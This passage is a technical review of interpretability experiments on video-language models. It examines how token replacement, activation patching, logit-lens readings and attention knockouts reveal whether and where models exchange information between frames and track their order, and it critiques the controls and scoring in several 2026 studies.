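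Zhang and colleagues replaced the object's tokens, 354 on average, in a LLaVA-NeXT model trained on video, and accuracy on open questions fell from 100% to 17.3%. When they replaced 900 random tokens instead, accuracy fell only to 89.3%. The object's tokens clearly mattered more, but the choice of questions exaggerates the difference. The test included only questions that the model answered correctly with the original video and incorrectly when the object was masked, so a large drop in accuracy was almost certain.

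Replacing 100 random tokens lowered the accuracy of the video-trained LLaVA-OneVision to 90.5%, and replacing 900 lowered it to 90.4%. Replacing just 13 tokens with unusually long vectors lowered it to 90.3%. Because almost any replacement lowered this model's accuracy by about ten points, regardless of the number of tokens, the 60.8% that remained without the object's tokens should be compared with 90% rather than 100%.

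Zhang and colleagues then replaced an object's video tokens with the embedding of its name, such as "towel". Accuracy on open questions rose from 17.3% to 82.9%, while a wrong name lowered it. They conclude that the model reasons with a concept close to language. Questions of the form "Which object...?" allow a simpler explanation, because the inserted word may be the answer itself, and the model only has to repeat it.

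A positive result from token replacement shows that the model's output depended on something at those positions. It doesn't show which later token used that information, or whether its timing mattered. A null result may occur because the same content is still available in a neighbouring frame or in other tokens of the same frame.

### Copying values from one video to another

Activation patching tests whether changing an internal value is enough to shift the model's answer. For the jacket clips, a researcher would run the model on "wear jacket" and save its internal vectors, then run it on "take off jacket" and replace the vectors for frame 20's tokens in layer 10 with the saved ones. If the answer shifts towards "wear jacket", the saved vectors carried information that the model uses to tell the two actions apart. If it doesn't shift, the vectors may have been alike in both runs, or the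 other frames may have outweighed them. To test the links into frame 20 more narrowly, the researcher can copy only what the attention part of the layer added to that frame's tokens.

The choice of videos matters because two clips usually differ in the person, the room and the light as well as the action, and a patch copies all of these differences. If the second clip is the first played backwards, both contain the same pictures, but position 20 holds a different picture in each, so a patch there still copies more than the order.

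Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, applied patching to a 12-layer video transformer (layers 0 to 11) that sorts clips into action categories and neither receives nor produces text. The experiment used one pair of ten-second clips, one showing a bowling strike and the other a gutter ball. The model correctly labels both "bowling", but its internal vectors for the two clips differ, and the average length of the difference more than triples between layer 5 and layer 11.

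To find which parts produce this difference, Chereddy copied the output of one component at a time from the strike run into the gutter run. Each component was the attention part or the feed-forward network (the "MLP" of the title) of a single layer. The score for each copied output, or patch, is the percentage of the original difference at layer 11 that it recovers.

| Component | Layer 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
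|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 54 | 50 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 44 | 48 |
| Feed-forward network | 60 | 57 | 49 | 43 | 42 | 59 | 43 |

Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence and the feed-forward networks compose it into the concept of success, but the results support a weaker claim. Average recovery is 45.5% for attention and 50.5% for the feed-forward networks, and attention recovers more in layer 10. The recoveries add up to 672%, so they can't be shares of a single whole. In the strike run, a feed-forward network's input already contains information from the strike, so copying its output also copies what earlier attention layers gathered.

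The score can overstate the patch's effect. It divides the length of the change caused by the patch by the length of the original difference, and uses the direction of the change only to decide whether the score is positive or negative. Suppose the original difference is (100, 0) and the patch causes a change of (10, 50). The length of that change is about 51, so the score is 51%, although the patch moved the vector only 10% of the way towards the strike run.

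In a separate test, Chereddy set 313 tokens to zero, the tenth of the total that contributed most to the label "bowling". In the strike clip, the score for "bowling" fell only from 17.00 to 16.66, while the next category scored about 9. Chereddy takes this as evidence that the signal for the outcome is independent of the classification. But both clips belong to the category "bowling", so that score could stay high whether or not the signal for the outcome remained.

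Chereddy acknowledges that with a single pair, the signal might depend on details such as the background. The study demonstrates patching on video, but its model doesn't process text, so it can't show how a video-language model passes information from frames to words.

### Reading the middle layers

The logit lens and probes do not change the model's computation. To use the logit lens, a researcher takes a token's vector from a middle layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally turns the final vector into scores for every word. If "sleeve" gets the highest score for a patch of the jacket clip, the patch's vector is already close to the form the model uses to produce that word.

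Kim and colleagues applied the lens to every video token in a 13-billion-parameter model. They counted how often the top word came from a list of 19 spatial words, such as "table" and "door", or a list of 13 temporal words, such as "open" and "throw". Spatial words appeared in very early layers, and temporal words appeared from the middle layers onwards. The temporal list also contains "on", "up" and "down", which can describe position as well as movement.

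Zhang and colleagues instead measured the share of an object's tokens whose top word named that object. This share was low in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kim and colleagues plotted normalized frequencies, which can be high in a layer even if few tokens in that layer produce a listed word.

If a word appears under the lens, the information is present in a form close to the output, but the answer may not depend on it. If no fitting word appears, the vector may still hold the information in a form that the output matrix can't decode, which is especially likely in early layers.

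Probes can find information in other forms because researchers train them to find it. For example, a probe might receive the vectors of two frames and learn to predict which frame came first. If it succeeds on new videos, the vectors contain information about the frames' order, though the model may never use it. If it fails, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple or have had too few training examples.

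Chereddy's study shows that a probe can succeed for trivial reasons. A probe trained to tell the strike run from the gutter run reached 100% accuracy at layer 0, before the model could have worked out how the throw ended. With only two videos to tell apart, the probe could use any difference between them, and Chereddy treats the result as a failed experiment.

*From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026), a study of how image-language models separate objects in a picture, combines probes with a knockout. It trains a probe for each layer on the normal model, freezes the probes, then blocks attention from chosen tokens and applies the same probes again. To test whether links between frames supply information about order in a video, one could train probes for order, cut those links and see in which layers the probes can no longer read the order. A frozen probe might also fail because the cut has moved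 the vectors outside the range it was trained on, so one would want to check whether frozen probes can still read something the cut shouldn't affect, such as the colour of the jacket.

### Other explanations for a drop

The same problem affects knockouts in general. A model trained with full attention has never processed an input with millions of links missing, so its answers might get worse simply because its vectors are unusual. To check for this, one can cut the same number of links at random.

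Kim and colleagues did so as part of a test that reverses the ordinary knockout. They kept only the links they had identified as important in earlier knockouts and cut the rest. The table shows accuracy on TVBench and TOMATO, two collections of questions about change over time.

| Model and links kept | TVBench | TOMATO |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B trained on video, all links | 51.5 | 30.2 |
| Selected 42% | 51.2 | 29.2 |
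| Random 42% | 40.1 | 23.1 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, all links | 55.2 | 28.0 |
| Selected 58% | 57.2 | 28.7 |
| Random 58% | 22.2 | 13.9 |

The selected links were nearly enough on their own, and the number of links can't explain why. TOMATO gives cleaner evidence than TVBench because Kim and colleagues chose the links using one of TVBench's tasks. The random control is harsh, however, because random cuts can also remove links between words, which a model needs to understand any question. VideoLLaMA3's 22.2% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the model had largely stopped working. A stricter control would cut the same number of links of the same kind in the same layers.

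Cutting links between frames removes both the content of the earlier frames and the information that they came earlier. To separate the two, Shi and colleagues repeated one of their knockouts on reversed clips, using yes-or-no questions whose correct answer changes when the clip runs backwards. The pattern of effects also flipped, which would be unexpected if the effects depended only on the amount of visual content.

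Redundant routes produce the opposite error, a null result for a link the model uses. If the order of two events can reach the answer through either the later frame's tokens or the question tokens, cutting one route may change nothing. One can test for this by cutting each route alone and then both together. If only the joint cut lowers the answer's probability, either route was enough by itself.

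The choice of questions can also create a drop in accuracy. Kim and colleagues and Suharitdamrong and colleagues trace only questions that the model answered correctly. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026), a study of audio models, defends this practice by arguing that the effect of blocking a route is hard to interpret when the answer is already wrong. But correct answers include lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-option questions and guesses the other 60, getting 30 of them right. The researcher keeps the 70 questions it answered correctly. If a meaningless disturbance made the model guess again on the 30 it had guessed right, it would get about 15 of them wrong, and accuracy on the selected questions would drop from 100% to about 79%. The researcher could measure how much of a drop comes from lucky guesses by making random cuts on the same questions.

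Researchers can also test questions the model got wrong. When Kim and colleagues blocked links between frames on such questions, the probability of the wrong answer fell in some cases, as if the links had carried a misleading signal. In others it rose, which they attribute to static bias. Averaging the two groups could have given a change near zero, which would have looked like no effect.

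## At which depth do frames exchange information, and how much does it matter?

Three studies have cut the links between frames in video-language models, and their results appear to conflict. Kim and colleagues found that answers depend heavily on these links in the first half of the model. Shi and colleagues found a smaller loss from cutting them at a similar depth. Gou and colleagues cut the links in every layer, and accuracy hardly changed. All three studies appeared at peer-reviewed conferences in 2026, and most of the models they tested have about 7 billion parameters.

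### The first half of the layers

Kim and colleagues started from LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model trained on still images, and trained it further on 874,000 video samples. They tested it with 8 frames per clip on five tasks from TVBench. Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues built this benchmark in *Lost in Time* (2024) so that a single frame should not be enough to answer its questions. Kim and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then blocked cross-frame attention in the first 16 of the model's 32 layers.

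The raw drops in accuracy are hard to compare because guessing gives 50% on questions with two options and 25% on questions with four. The last column of the table therefore divides each drop by the difference between 100% and the guessing score.

| Task | Example of what the model must decide | Guessing | Drop (points) | Share of the margin over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action antonym | Wear or take off a jacket | 50% | 24.1 | 48% |
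| Action sequence | Which of two actions came first | 50% | 20.2 | 40% |
| Scene transition | From the bedroom to the street, or the reverse | 50% | 18.0 | 36% |
| Moving direction | Which of four ways a cube moves | 25% | 44.8 | 60% |
| Object count | How many metal objects move at the start | 25% | 60.8 | 81% |

The raw drop for object count is more than three times that for scene transition, but after the correction it is only a little over twice as large. The model still scores above chance in every task. The remaining accuracy may come from question tokens that compare the frames directly, from clues in single frames, or from luck. When Kim and colleagues blocked the links in layers 17 to 32 instead, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 1.7 points.

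Lucky guesses among the selected questions could also account for part of the drops. If the model knew only 48 of 100 answers on scene transition and guessed the rest, guessing again on the questions it had guessed correctly would produce the whole drop for that task. Lucky guesses could explain the drop for object count only if the model's original accuracy was about 29%, barely above chance.

The results for the original image-only model make luck a less likely explanation. That model probably owes more of its correct answers to guessing, so if blocking cross-frame attention merely made models guess again, it should have hurt this model most. Yet when Kim and colleagues blocked that attention in windows of nine layers, the model's answers barely changed in most of the tasks. They conclude that training on video teaches a model to use links between frames. The comparison supports this, but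 the questions an image-only model gets right may be the ones a single frame can answer, where links between frames would add nothing.

The effect also appears without answer options. Kim and colleagues turned three of the tasks into sentences for the model to complete, and blocking the same layers again lowered the probability of its answer. When the model answered freely, its answer had a purple sphere moving to the right without blocking and to the left with it.

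To locate the effect more precisely, they slid the nine-layer window through four models and averaged the results over blocks of five layers. The table shows the relative change in the answer's probability on action antonym questions and, for comparison, the effect of stopping question tokens from attending to the video.

| Model | Between frames, layers 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | Question to video, layers 6–10 | 11–15 |
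|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, video-trained | −4.2% | −11.1% | −6.3% | −15.1% | −21.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B, video-trained | −0.7% | −11.2% | −11.1% | −16.7% | −29.1% |
| Mini-InternVL-4B, video-trained | −2.3% | −11.1% | −11.5% | −24.4% | −35.0% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | −65.1% | −61.4% | −14.9% | −7.2% | −18.5% |

From layer 21 onwards, blocking links between frames changed the probability by at most 0.3% in any of the models. In the first three models, frames exchange information mainly in layers 6 to 15, even though the 13-billion-parameter model has 40 layers and the other two have 32. In VideoLLaMA3, the largest drop in probability comes in the first five layers and is about six times the largest drop in the other models. Part of this drop may be due to a general breakdown, since VideoLLaMA3 also did worse than guessing when Kim and colleagues cut links at random.

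### A smaller loss at a similar depth

Shi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on TempCompass, a benchmark with questions about actions, speed, direction, changes in an object's attributes and the order of events. Each clip reached the language model as four merged pairs of frames. They blocked attention between the pairs in windows of five layers and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. It fell most when they blocked attention near layer 10 of 28, by 4 to 6 percentage points depending on the question format.

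Kim and colleagues' drops of 18 to 61 points aren't directly comparable with this loss of 4 to 6 points, because the larger drops came from cutting 16 layers at once and counting changed answers. Their nine-layer windows are a fairer comparison, and in three of the four models those lowered the answer's probability by about 11% at most. If the correct answer had an average probability of 0.65 in Qwen2.5-VL, a loss of 4 to 6 points would be a relative loss of 6% to 9%. The two studies would then roughly agree on the size of the effect as well as its depth, at least for models other than VideoLLaMA3.

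They also agree that exchange between frames matters little in the late layers. When Shi and colleagues switched off attention between frames in layers 20 to 28, accuracy on TempCompass went from 70.8% to 70.5% on yes-or-no questions and stayed at 66.5% on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on NExT-QA, another set of video questions, went from 75.1% to 75.2%, but that result adds little evidence because NExT-QA hardly tests the order of events. Cores and colleagues found that Tarsier-34B, an open video-language model with 34 billion parameters, scored 79.0% on NExT-QA with the original videos and 78.5% with the frames shuffled.

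### The same area in every earlier frame

Shi and colleagues then asked which links between frames the model needs most. For this experiment, they let the question tokens attend only to the last of the four merged frames, so that anything from earlier frames had to arrive through links between frames. Within each five-layer window, they allowed one of three patterns:

| Pattern | Where a token in the last frame may look | Earlier tokens it can reach |
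|---|---|---|
| Same area, all earlier frames | The same or neighbouring positions in frames 1 to 3 | About 300 |
| Whole previous frame | All of frame 3 | About 300 |
| Same area, previous frame | The same or neighbouring positions in frame 3 | About 100 |

When each token's links to earlier frames were limited to the same area in all of those frames, the probability of the correct answer fell by less than 1 percentage point at every depth. It fell further when the links were limited to the whole previous frame, although this pattern allows more links overall. A token in frame 2, 3 or 4 can reach about 100, 200 or 300 tokens in earlier frames, respectively, under the first pattern, and about 300 in each case under the second.

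The result suggests that the model benefits more from attending far back in time than from attending to the whole picture. In the jacket clip, a token on the sleeve would gain more from the area around the sleeve at three earlier moments than from the entire room at the previous moment. TimeSformer's divided attention, in which a patch first attends to the same position in the other frames, builds a narrower version of this pattern into the network.

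The "same area", however, covers about 100 of the frame's roughly 300 tokens, or about a third, so an object can move some distance and still be inside it. The experiment also used only four merged frames. In a longer clip, an object may leave its original area, and links restricted to that area would miss it.

Of the two patterns that reach only the previous frame, the one that covers the whole frame worked better in the early layers than the one that covers only the matching area. This advantage faded in deeper layers, which Shi and colleagues interpret as a shift from global context to local detail.

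### Cutting one kind of attention in every layer

Gou and colleagues tested four models with 7 billion parameters each: LongVA, InternVideo2.5, LLaVA-Video and LLaVA-OneVision. They gave each model 32 frames per video and took the questions from MVBench, a set of 20 tasks on short clips; EgoSchema, which uses three-minute first-person videos; and Video-MME, whose videos are up to about an hour long. For each model, they removed one of the three kinds of attention from all layers at once.

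Removing either cross-frame or within-frame attention reduced accuracy only slightly, but removing text-to-video attention reduced it sharply. Gou and colleagues conclude that the models understand videos mainly by using the words of the question to retrieve information from the frames, and that the exchange among video tokens contributes much less.

The order of these results follows largely from the architecture. The answer comes from a text token, so if no text token can attend to the video, the model answers without any information from it. Cross-frame attention can influence the answer only by changing video tokens that some text token later attends to. Cutting all text-to-video links therefore removes whatever cross-frame attention contributed, along with everything else from the video. It is more surprising that the models lost so little without cross-frame attention.

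Within-frame attention in the language model has a small effect, possibly because the encoder has already combined information across the patches of each frame.

When Gou and colleagues cut windows of four layers instead, text-to-video attention again mattered most at most positions. Cutting most windows had little effect, but cutting some in the middle of the model, for example around layers 12 to 16, caused a large drop. In Kim and colleagues' table, text-to-video links also matter more than links between frames in three of the four models, all except VideoLLaMA3, so the studies mostly agree on that ranking.

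In a further test, aimed at saving computation, Gou and colleagues removed all video tokens after layer 18. In a second version, they also blocked cross-frame attention in layers 1 to 8. The table shows what the additional block changed.

| Model | Video-MME | MVBench | EgoSchema |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video, video tokens removed late | 62.0 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| The same, plus no cross-frame attention in layers 1–8 | 60.0 | 60.8 | 58.2 |
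| LLaVA-OneVision, video tokens removed late | 58.2 | 57.3 | 64.4 |
| The same, plus no cross-frame attention in layers 1–8 | 58.0 | 57.6 | 65.2 |

Five of the six changes are smaller than one point, and three of them are gains. This test alone would not contradict the other two studies, because frames could still exchange information in layers 9 to 15. The cut in all layers prevents that exchange too.

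### Why do the studies disagree?

The benchmarks are the most likely reason. Cores and colleagues tested how well models do without information about time on MVBench, one of the three benchmarks that Gou and colleagues used. They gave models the text alone, a single random frame, the frames in shuffled order, or the video backwards. The table shows the results for Tarsier-34B.

| Input | MVBench | TVBench |
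|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Text only | 35.7 | 34.4 |
| One random frame | 45.1 | 35.0 |
| Shuffled video | 61.2 | 38.0 |
| Reversed video | 67.7 | 27.2 |
| Original video | 67.6 | 55.5 |

Playing the video backwards made no difference to the model's average score on MVBench, but it pushed the score below chance on TVBench, as one would expect from a model that follows the order of the frames it receives. GPT-4o scored 49.0% on MVBench's fine-grained action recognition task from one frame and 51.0% from the video, although the task sounds temporal. Cores and colleagues call this spatial bias. It makes static bias hard to detect in a model, because a model can score well by answering from a typical frame. It can also hide the effect of cutting links between frames, as Kinetics-400 did for TimeSformer.

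MVBench also contains questions that need several frames but not their order, which may explain why accuracy was so much higher with shuffled videos than with single frames. For these questions, the question tokens can collect information from each frame separately, without any exchange between frames. A model that loses no accuracy under Gou and colleagues' cut may therefore still use the whole video.

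For EgoSchema and Video-MME, the evidence is less direct. Gou and colleagues' models kept 48% to 70% of their original score without the video, but that includes correct guesses. LLaVA-Video scored 58.4% on EgoSchema with the video, and 48% of that is about 28%, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. Most of its advantage over guessing therefore came from the video. A test without video can show that a benchmark needs little video, but not whether the questions that do need it require one frame or many.

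Kim and colleagues provide a better test because they changed the questions and kept the model the same. Blocking links between frames in their video-trained 7-billion-parameter model clearly lowered the answer's probability on action-recognition questions from Video-MME. On spatial questions from the same benchmark, the drop was much smaller on average and varied widely between questions. The measured effect therefore depends on the type of question, and a single average over Video-MME, which Gou and colleagues also used, includes some questions that don't need these links.

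#### The number of frames

With 32 frames instead of 8, a model might rely less on any one link between frames, since neighbouring frames repeat each other. Kim and colleagues tested VideoLLaMA3 with 8 and with 24 frames on LongVideoBench, a benchmark of long videos. With both frame counts, the same layers mattered and the loss was smaller than on TVBench. Since the loss was smaller even with 8 frames, the number of frames can't be the only reason. Kim and colleagues suggest that many frames in a long video are irrelevant and that the questions describe more of the scene in words, but they did not test these explanations separately.

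#### Selecting the questions

Testing only questions the model originally answered correctly makes a drop look larger. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 two-option questions right. A cut makes 18% of the correct answers wrong, or 13.5, and makes 9 of the 25 wrong answers right. Kim and colleagues would report a drop of 18 points, while a benchmark score like those of Gou and colleagues would fall by only 4.5. Nobody has scored the same cut on the same questions both ways, so how much of the actual disagreement comes from this selection is unknown.

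#### Training and design

Training on video can't by itself explain the disagreement, because Gou and colleagues also tested models trained on video. Nor is Kim and colleagues' special training necessary for a large effect, since VideoLLaMA3 showed one as its developers released it. The particular training data may still matter. TVBench takes some of its videos from CLEVRER, a collection of synthetic scenes that Kim and colleagues also included in their training data. The questions about moving cubes and metal objects, the two tasks with the largest drops, probably come from CLEVRER. This is conjecture, but a model trained on such scenes may have learned to use links between frames for them and not for ordinary videos.

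A language model would also depend less on these links if its encoder had already combined the frames. This doesn't explain the result for LLaVA-OneVision, whose encoder processes each frame separately. Direct measurements of an encoder are rarer. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) examined an encoder with 32 layers, four of which might have been expected to connect different moments, and found exactly 0% cross-frame attention in every layer. The attention mask blocked exchange between frames, so in a model with this encoder, the language model has to combine them.

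#### Scoring

Kim and colleagues report accuracy and Shi and colleagues report probabilities, so differences in scoring matter when comparing their results. Scoring differences can't explain why Kim and colleagues' results conflict with those of Gou and colleagues, because both studies measured accuracy. Still, the scoring method can have a surprisingly large effect on results for questions about time. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B to choose between two Italian descriptions of a video. In the temporal questions, the descriptions differed in phrases such as "right after" and "before".

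| Questions | Qwen2.5-VL, letter | Qwen2.5-VL, full sentence | LLaVA-OneVision, letter | LLaVA-OneVision, full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69% | 67% | 69% | 68% |
| Temporal | 77% | 43% | 73% | 44% |
| Causal | 84% | 81% | 83% | 81% |

When the models answered with a letter, both did well on the temporal questions. When Testa and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two full sentences, both models scored below the 50% chance level on these questions, while the spatial and causal results barely changed. They suspect that the models assign higher probabilities to some expressions of time than others, whatever the video shows. Their experiment did not cut links between frames, so it can't settle this dispute, but it does show that a low score on a question about order may come from the wording.

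Of these explanations, only question type has support from a comparison within one model, and Cores and colleagues' results also suggest that it matters. Selecting correct answers must also contribute, but nobody has measured how much. The roles of training data and of frame counts above 24 remain conjecture. A direct test would cut cross-frame attention in all layers of Gou and colleagues' four models and score every TVBench question.

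### What happens when the model is wrong

Kim and colleagues cut links between frames on questions the video-trained model had answered incorrectly. This lowered the probability of the wrong answer in some cases and raised it in others, and both patterns appeared in the action antonym and moving direction tasks.

The jacket clip can show how both might happen. Suppose the person is putting the jacket on, but the model answers "take off jacket". In one case, the model is undecided from the separate frames alone and gives "take off" a probability of 0.45. The links between frames carry a misleading signal that raises it to 0.80. Cutting them brings the probability back to 0.45, and the model answers correctly. In the other case, the frames show the jacket hanging off one shoulder, and from these alone the model gives "take off" a probability of 0.85. The links lower this to 0.60, which is not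 enough to change the answer, and cutting them returns it to 0.85. Kim and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to static bias.

If this is right, the two kinds of failure need different remedies. When links mislead the model, it has to learn to compare frames more accurately. When static bias is the problem, the comparison already favors the right answer but is too weak to outweigh what a single frame suggests. Kim and colleagues recommend training models to represent change earlier and rely less on static scenes.

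They also found that the later route, from the video through the question tokens to the last token, looked similar in failures and successes. They infer that the mistake usually arises while the video tokens are forming, and that the later layers pass it on. This is plausible, but the similarity shows only that the model used the same links. The question tokens could attend to the right frames at the usual depth and still combine them wrongly.

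Dividing failures into two kinds also needs a control. Any disturbance will raise some probabilities and lower others, so sorting failures by the direction of the change would produce two groups even if the links had neither hurt nor helped. A researcher could check for static bias by showing the model single frames from each clip it got wrong. If static bias caused the error, most of those frames should lead to the same wrong answer, and this should happen more often in the group where cutting the links raised that answer's probability.

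## How does the model know which frame came first?

A model can use links between frames to answer a question about order only if something in its computation distinguishes earlier frames from later ones. The two parts that could do this are the positional encoding and the causal mask. Much design work has gone into the encoding, but the mask has mattered more in the experiments so far.

### Three frames and a mask

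Suppose a clip has three frames with one token each, and each token is a single number that measures how far on the jacket is. Putting it on gives 0, 3, 6 and taking it off gives 6, 3, 0. The model has no positional encoding, and the example leaves out the residual connection. Each token attends equally to all the tokens it may attend to, and its output is their average.

Without the mask, every token becomes 3 in both clips, so the model can't distinguish the clips. With the mask, frame 1 averages only its own token, frame 2 averages two tokens, and frame 3 averages all three.

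| Clip | Stage | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting on | Input | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| | After layer 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| | After layer 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Taking off | Input | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| | After layer 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| | After layer 2 | 6 | 5.25 | 4.5 |

After layer 1, the last token is 3 in both clips, because it has averaged the same three numbers. The earlier tokens have averaged different numbers in each clip, so the last token's value differs between the clips after layer 2. The order of the frames is now part of the tokens' content, and later layers can use it without any information about positions.

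With the residual connection but no mask, the model would hold the same three values for both clips, but in reverse order. Attention without position information doesn't depend on order, so a question token would still get the same result from both clips.

### Removing and shuffling the positions

Shi and colleagues tested how much Qwen2.5-VL-7B depends on its encoding by removing it from one layer at a time and measuring the probability of the correct answer on TempCompass. Removing it from the first layer lowered that probability by up to 60 percentage points. Removing it from a later layer mostly changed the probability by no more than 2 points.

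The loss in the first layer came from the text. Shuffling the position numbers of the question tokens in that layer lowered the probability of the correct answer by 53.09 points on multiple-choice questions, while shuffling those of the video tokens raised it by 0.07 points. Without word order, a model can't distinguish "puts on the jacket, then opens the door" from the reverse, or match an option to its letter, so the large loss is weak evidence about how the model orders frames.

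The small losses are weaker evidence than they look, because the model applies its rotary encoding in every layer. Removing or shuffling the encoding in one layer leaves the correct positions available in the other 27.

Shi and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test by changing all layers at once. They either reversed the time numbers and left the frames in place, or reversed the frames and kept each frame's original number. In both cases the numbers run backwards along the row, and only the order of the pictures differs.

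| Test | Frames in the row | Time numbers in the row | Change in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers reversed | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1.13 to −1.76 |
| Frames reversed | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | up to −15.45 |

Reversing the frames changed the model's answers, even though each frame kept its time number, while reversing the numbers did not. If the model relied on the numbers, the opposite should have happened. The drop of 15.45 points doesn't mean that the model was confused, because a model that follows the frames should score lower on the original answer when they are reversed, as with the reversed videos of TVBench.

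### What a better encoding could add

These results describe what one model learned to use, on clips of only four merged frames. They don't show that a better encoding would be useless, and Shi and colleagues limit their conclusion to current models.

The mask gives the model the order of the frames but not the time between them. If one clip has a frame every half second and another every two seconds, the mask is the same for both. The model needs another signal to answer questions about speed or elapsed time. This is a good reason to tie the position encoding to seconds, as in Qwen2.5-VL, or to write the time into the row, as in Qwen3-VL.

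The mask's signal may also weaken in long videos. With even averaging, as in the three-frame example, swapping neighbouring frames at places k and k + 1 changes only one average in the first layer, by the difference between the frames divided by k. If the frames differ by 3, the change is 1.5 at the second place and 0.03 at the hundredth. By contrast, the time numbers of neighbouring frames stay equally far apart throughout a video. Real attention heads don't average evenly and can lose less of the mask's signal, but a test with four merged frames can't show how much less.

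Changing the encoding in a trained model can't determine how useful the encoding is, because the model may never have needed it in training. A fair test would train two models on the same data with different encodings, then score them on long videos and on questions about duration as well as order. It would also show whether training can make a model use a signal that Qwen2.5-VL makes little use of.

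### Does the last frame collect the others?

In the three-frame example, the last token holds a number that depends on the whole sequence. Shi and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in Qwen2.5-VL by letting the question tokens attend to only one of the four merged frames, in windows of five layers. The probability of the correct answer on multiple-choice questions fell by more than 8 points when the question tokens could attend only to the first frame, but typically by less than 2 points when they could attend only to the last.

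The model may have combined information from the earlier frames into the last one, or the last frame may simply show how the event ended. For example, the model could infer "wear jacket" from a picture of someone with the jacket fully on, without using earlier frames.

Shi and colleagues repeated this test on reversed clips, and the pattern of effects flipped. Access to only the opening frame now raised the probability, and access to only the last frame lowered it most. The pattern also flipped when they reversed the position numbers along with the frames. They conclude that the model takes the order of the frames into account when combining them, instead of just accumulating visual content.

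The inversion fits that conclusion if the score still follows the answer that was correct for the original clip. But it also fits the simpler explanation that a single frame decides the answer. The reversed clip opens with the original's last frame, which shows the jacket fully on. If that frame favours the original answer in any position, reversing the clip will also invert the pattern. The test does rule out that the last position helps merely because it has access to the most content. Repeating the test with the links between frames cut would help distinguish the remaining explanations. If the last frame's advantage comes from information it has collected from other frames, the advantage should disappear.

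Shi and colleagues used the finding to save computation by letting the question tokens attend only to the last frame in layers 10 to 20. The last frame alone was not quite enough to maintain accuracy.

| Frames available to the question in layers 10–20 | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Captioning | Caption matching | NExT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.8 | 66.5 | 59.0 | 57.4 | 75.1 |
| Last only | 67.9 | 64.1 | 57.6 | 55.0 | 71.9 |

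The losses are modest given that three quarters of the video was hidden, although the question tokens could still attend to every frame in the other layers. The largest loss is on NExT-QA, which hardly tests order. The model probably lost visual details there, such as an object that appears only early in the clip, because the last frame can hold a summary of the change without holding every detail a question might ask about.

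### Shuffled, swapped and reversed clips

Changing the frames tests the whole model without altering its internals. Zhang and colleagues did this with questions about everyday actions from the STAR benchmark. As in their token replacements, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly before the change, so every model starts at 100% accuracy. A local swap mildly reorders nearby frames.

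| Model | Local swap | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, trained on video | 97.0 | 79.3 | 54.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, trained on single images | 97.4 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 89.6 | 89.1 | 79.4 |

Reversing a clip's frames hurts performance more than shuffling them, even though the reversed clip is smoother. This makes sense if the models go by the frames in the order shown. A reversed clip shows a coherent but opposite event, such as picking a towel up instead of putting it down, while a shuffled clip doesn't suggest any particular alternative.

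However, a model that relies heavily on the final frame would produce the same ranking, because reversal always puts the opening frame last and a random shuffle seldom does. The image-trained model gives some support to this explanation, since it lost as much as the video-trained model despite having no video training to teach it about order.

Swapping frames locally lowers Qwen2.5-VL's score about as much as shuffling them all. Part of that drop may therefore come from any disturbance to the input, for example because the model doesn't repeat lucky guesses. Only the additional 10 points it loses when the frames are reversed clearly indicate sensitivity to direction.

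Zhang and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the model's processing of a video in which a person stands up. They examined the same token position in successive frames and noted the most frequent words. Words related to "sitting" persisted into frames where the person had already begun to rise, then gradually gave way to words related to "standing". They interpret this as a frame-by-frame description that lags behind the action, without a robust representation of the transition itself.

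A strictly frame-by-frame description should not lag, though. The delay could arise because the token had mixed in information from earlier frames, which the mask allows, or because a person who has just begun to rise still looks seated. The model may also store the transition in other tokens, or in a form that the lens can't decode. Kim and colleagues' results with the lens suggest that video tokens can come to resemble words for change. One position in one video, the "standing up" clip, can't show that models lack representations of change in general.

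How much reordering hurts depends greatly on the questions. Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, gave LLaVA-OneVision-7B reversed and shuffled clips from eight standard benchmarks, and on several of them its accuracy fell slightly or not at all. To find questions that do depend on direction, they compared the model's probabilities for the answer options on the forward clip, p, with those on the reversed clip, q:

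D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

With two options, the score is 1.76 if the probabilities change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), and 0.04 if they change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2). The score therefore detects a small loss of confidence that doesn't change accuracy. The benchmarks TVBench, TempCompass and Vinoground scored high when averaged over three models, while NExT-QA scored low. The score can only find questions where direction affects these three models' probabilities, so it may miss questions that need order but that all three answer from a single frame.

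### Where is the order lost?

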